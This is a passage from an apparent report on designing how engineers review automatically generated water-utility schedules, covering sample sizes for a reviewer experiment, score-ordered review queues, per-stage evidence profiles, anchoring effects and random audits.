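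The main measures would be how many correct schedules people approve, how many incorrect ones they stop, how often they choose the right repair, and how long they take. A profile might improve the choice of repair without improving approvals, because a good fitted score already contains most of the information about whether the schedule is correct.

Suppose the profile raises the share of right repairs from 60% to 70%. Such an experiment would need about 350 independent repair decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. Decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so the real number is higher. If each person handles 12 faulty proposals and the correlation between their decisions is 0.05, each group needs about 46 people. Finding 138 water engineers for three groups would be difficult, but a company with many reviewers could run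 a similar test on its own pipeline.

### A score for the queue and a profile for the case

A system can also combine the two kinds of display. It uses one fitted score to decide which cases a reviewer sees and in what order, then shows the stage profile alongside the evidence when the reviewer opens a case.

The design also limits reading time. If a utility with many pumping stations has 100 proposals and reviewers open only the 20 with the lowest scores, an extra minute per profile adds 20 minutes instead of 100. The editors' workspace and PROBE already show components alongside a combined score, but nobody has fitted either score to outcomes, so reviewers might see the wrong cases first.

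A profile helps only if someone opens the case. If a wrong manual produces high signals at every stage, the proposal will get a high score and the engineer won't see it. Disagreement flags and vetoes can send some of these cases for review despite their scores, and random audits can show how many faults still get through.

The queue can also influence the engineer before they read anything, because they may expect the proposal at the top, which has the lowest score, to be wrong. If they are going to review all 20, the software could show the proposals in random order and reveal each score only after the engineer has recorded a first opinion. If there may not be time for every case, it makes more sense to keep the order and accept some influence.

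The evidence suggests showing the schedule and the relevant manual pages first in each case, then the stage signals and their track records. Claim-level links can stay closed until the engineer wants to check a claim, which would avoid the crowded screen that PaperTrail's users disliked.

The engineer should also record which stage was at fault whenever a schedule turns out to be wrong, in randomly audited cases as well as escalated ones. These records would show how often a low signal points to the real fault, so the utility could remove signals that mislead people.
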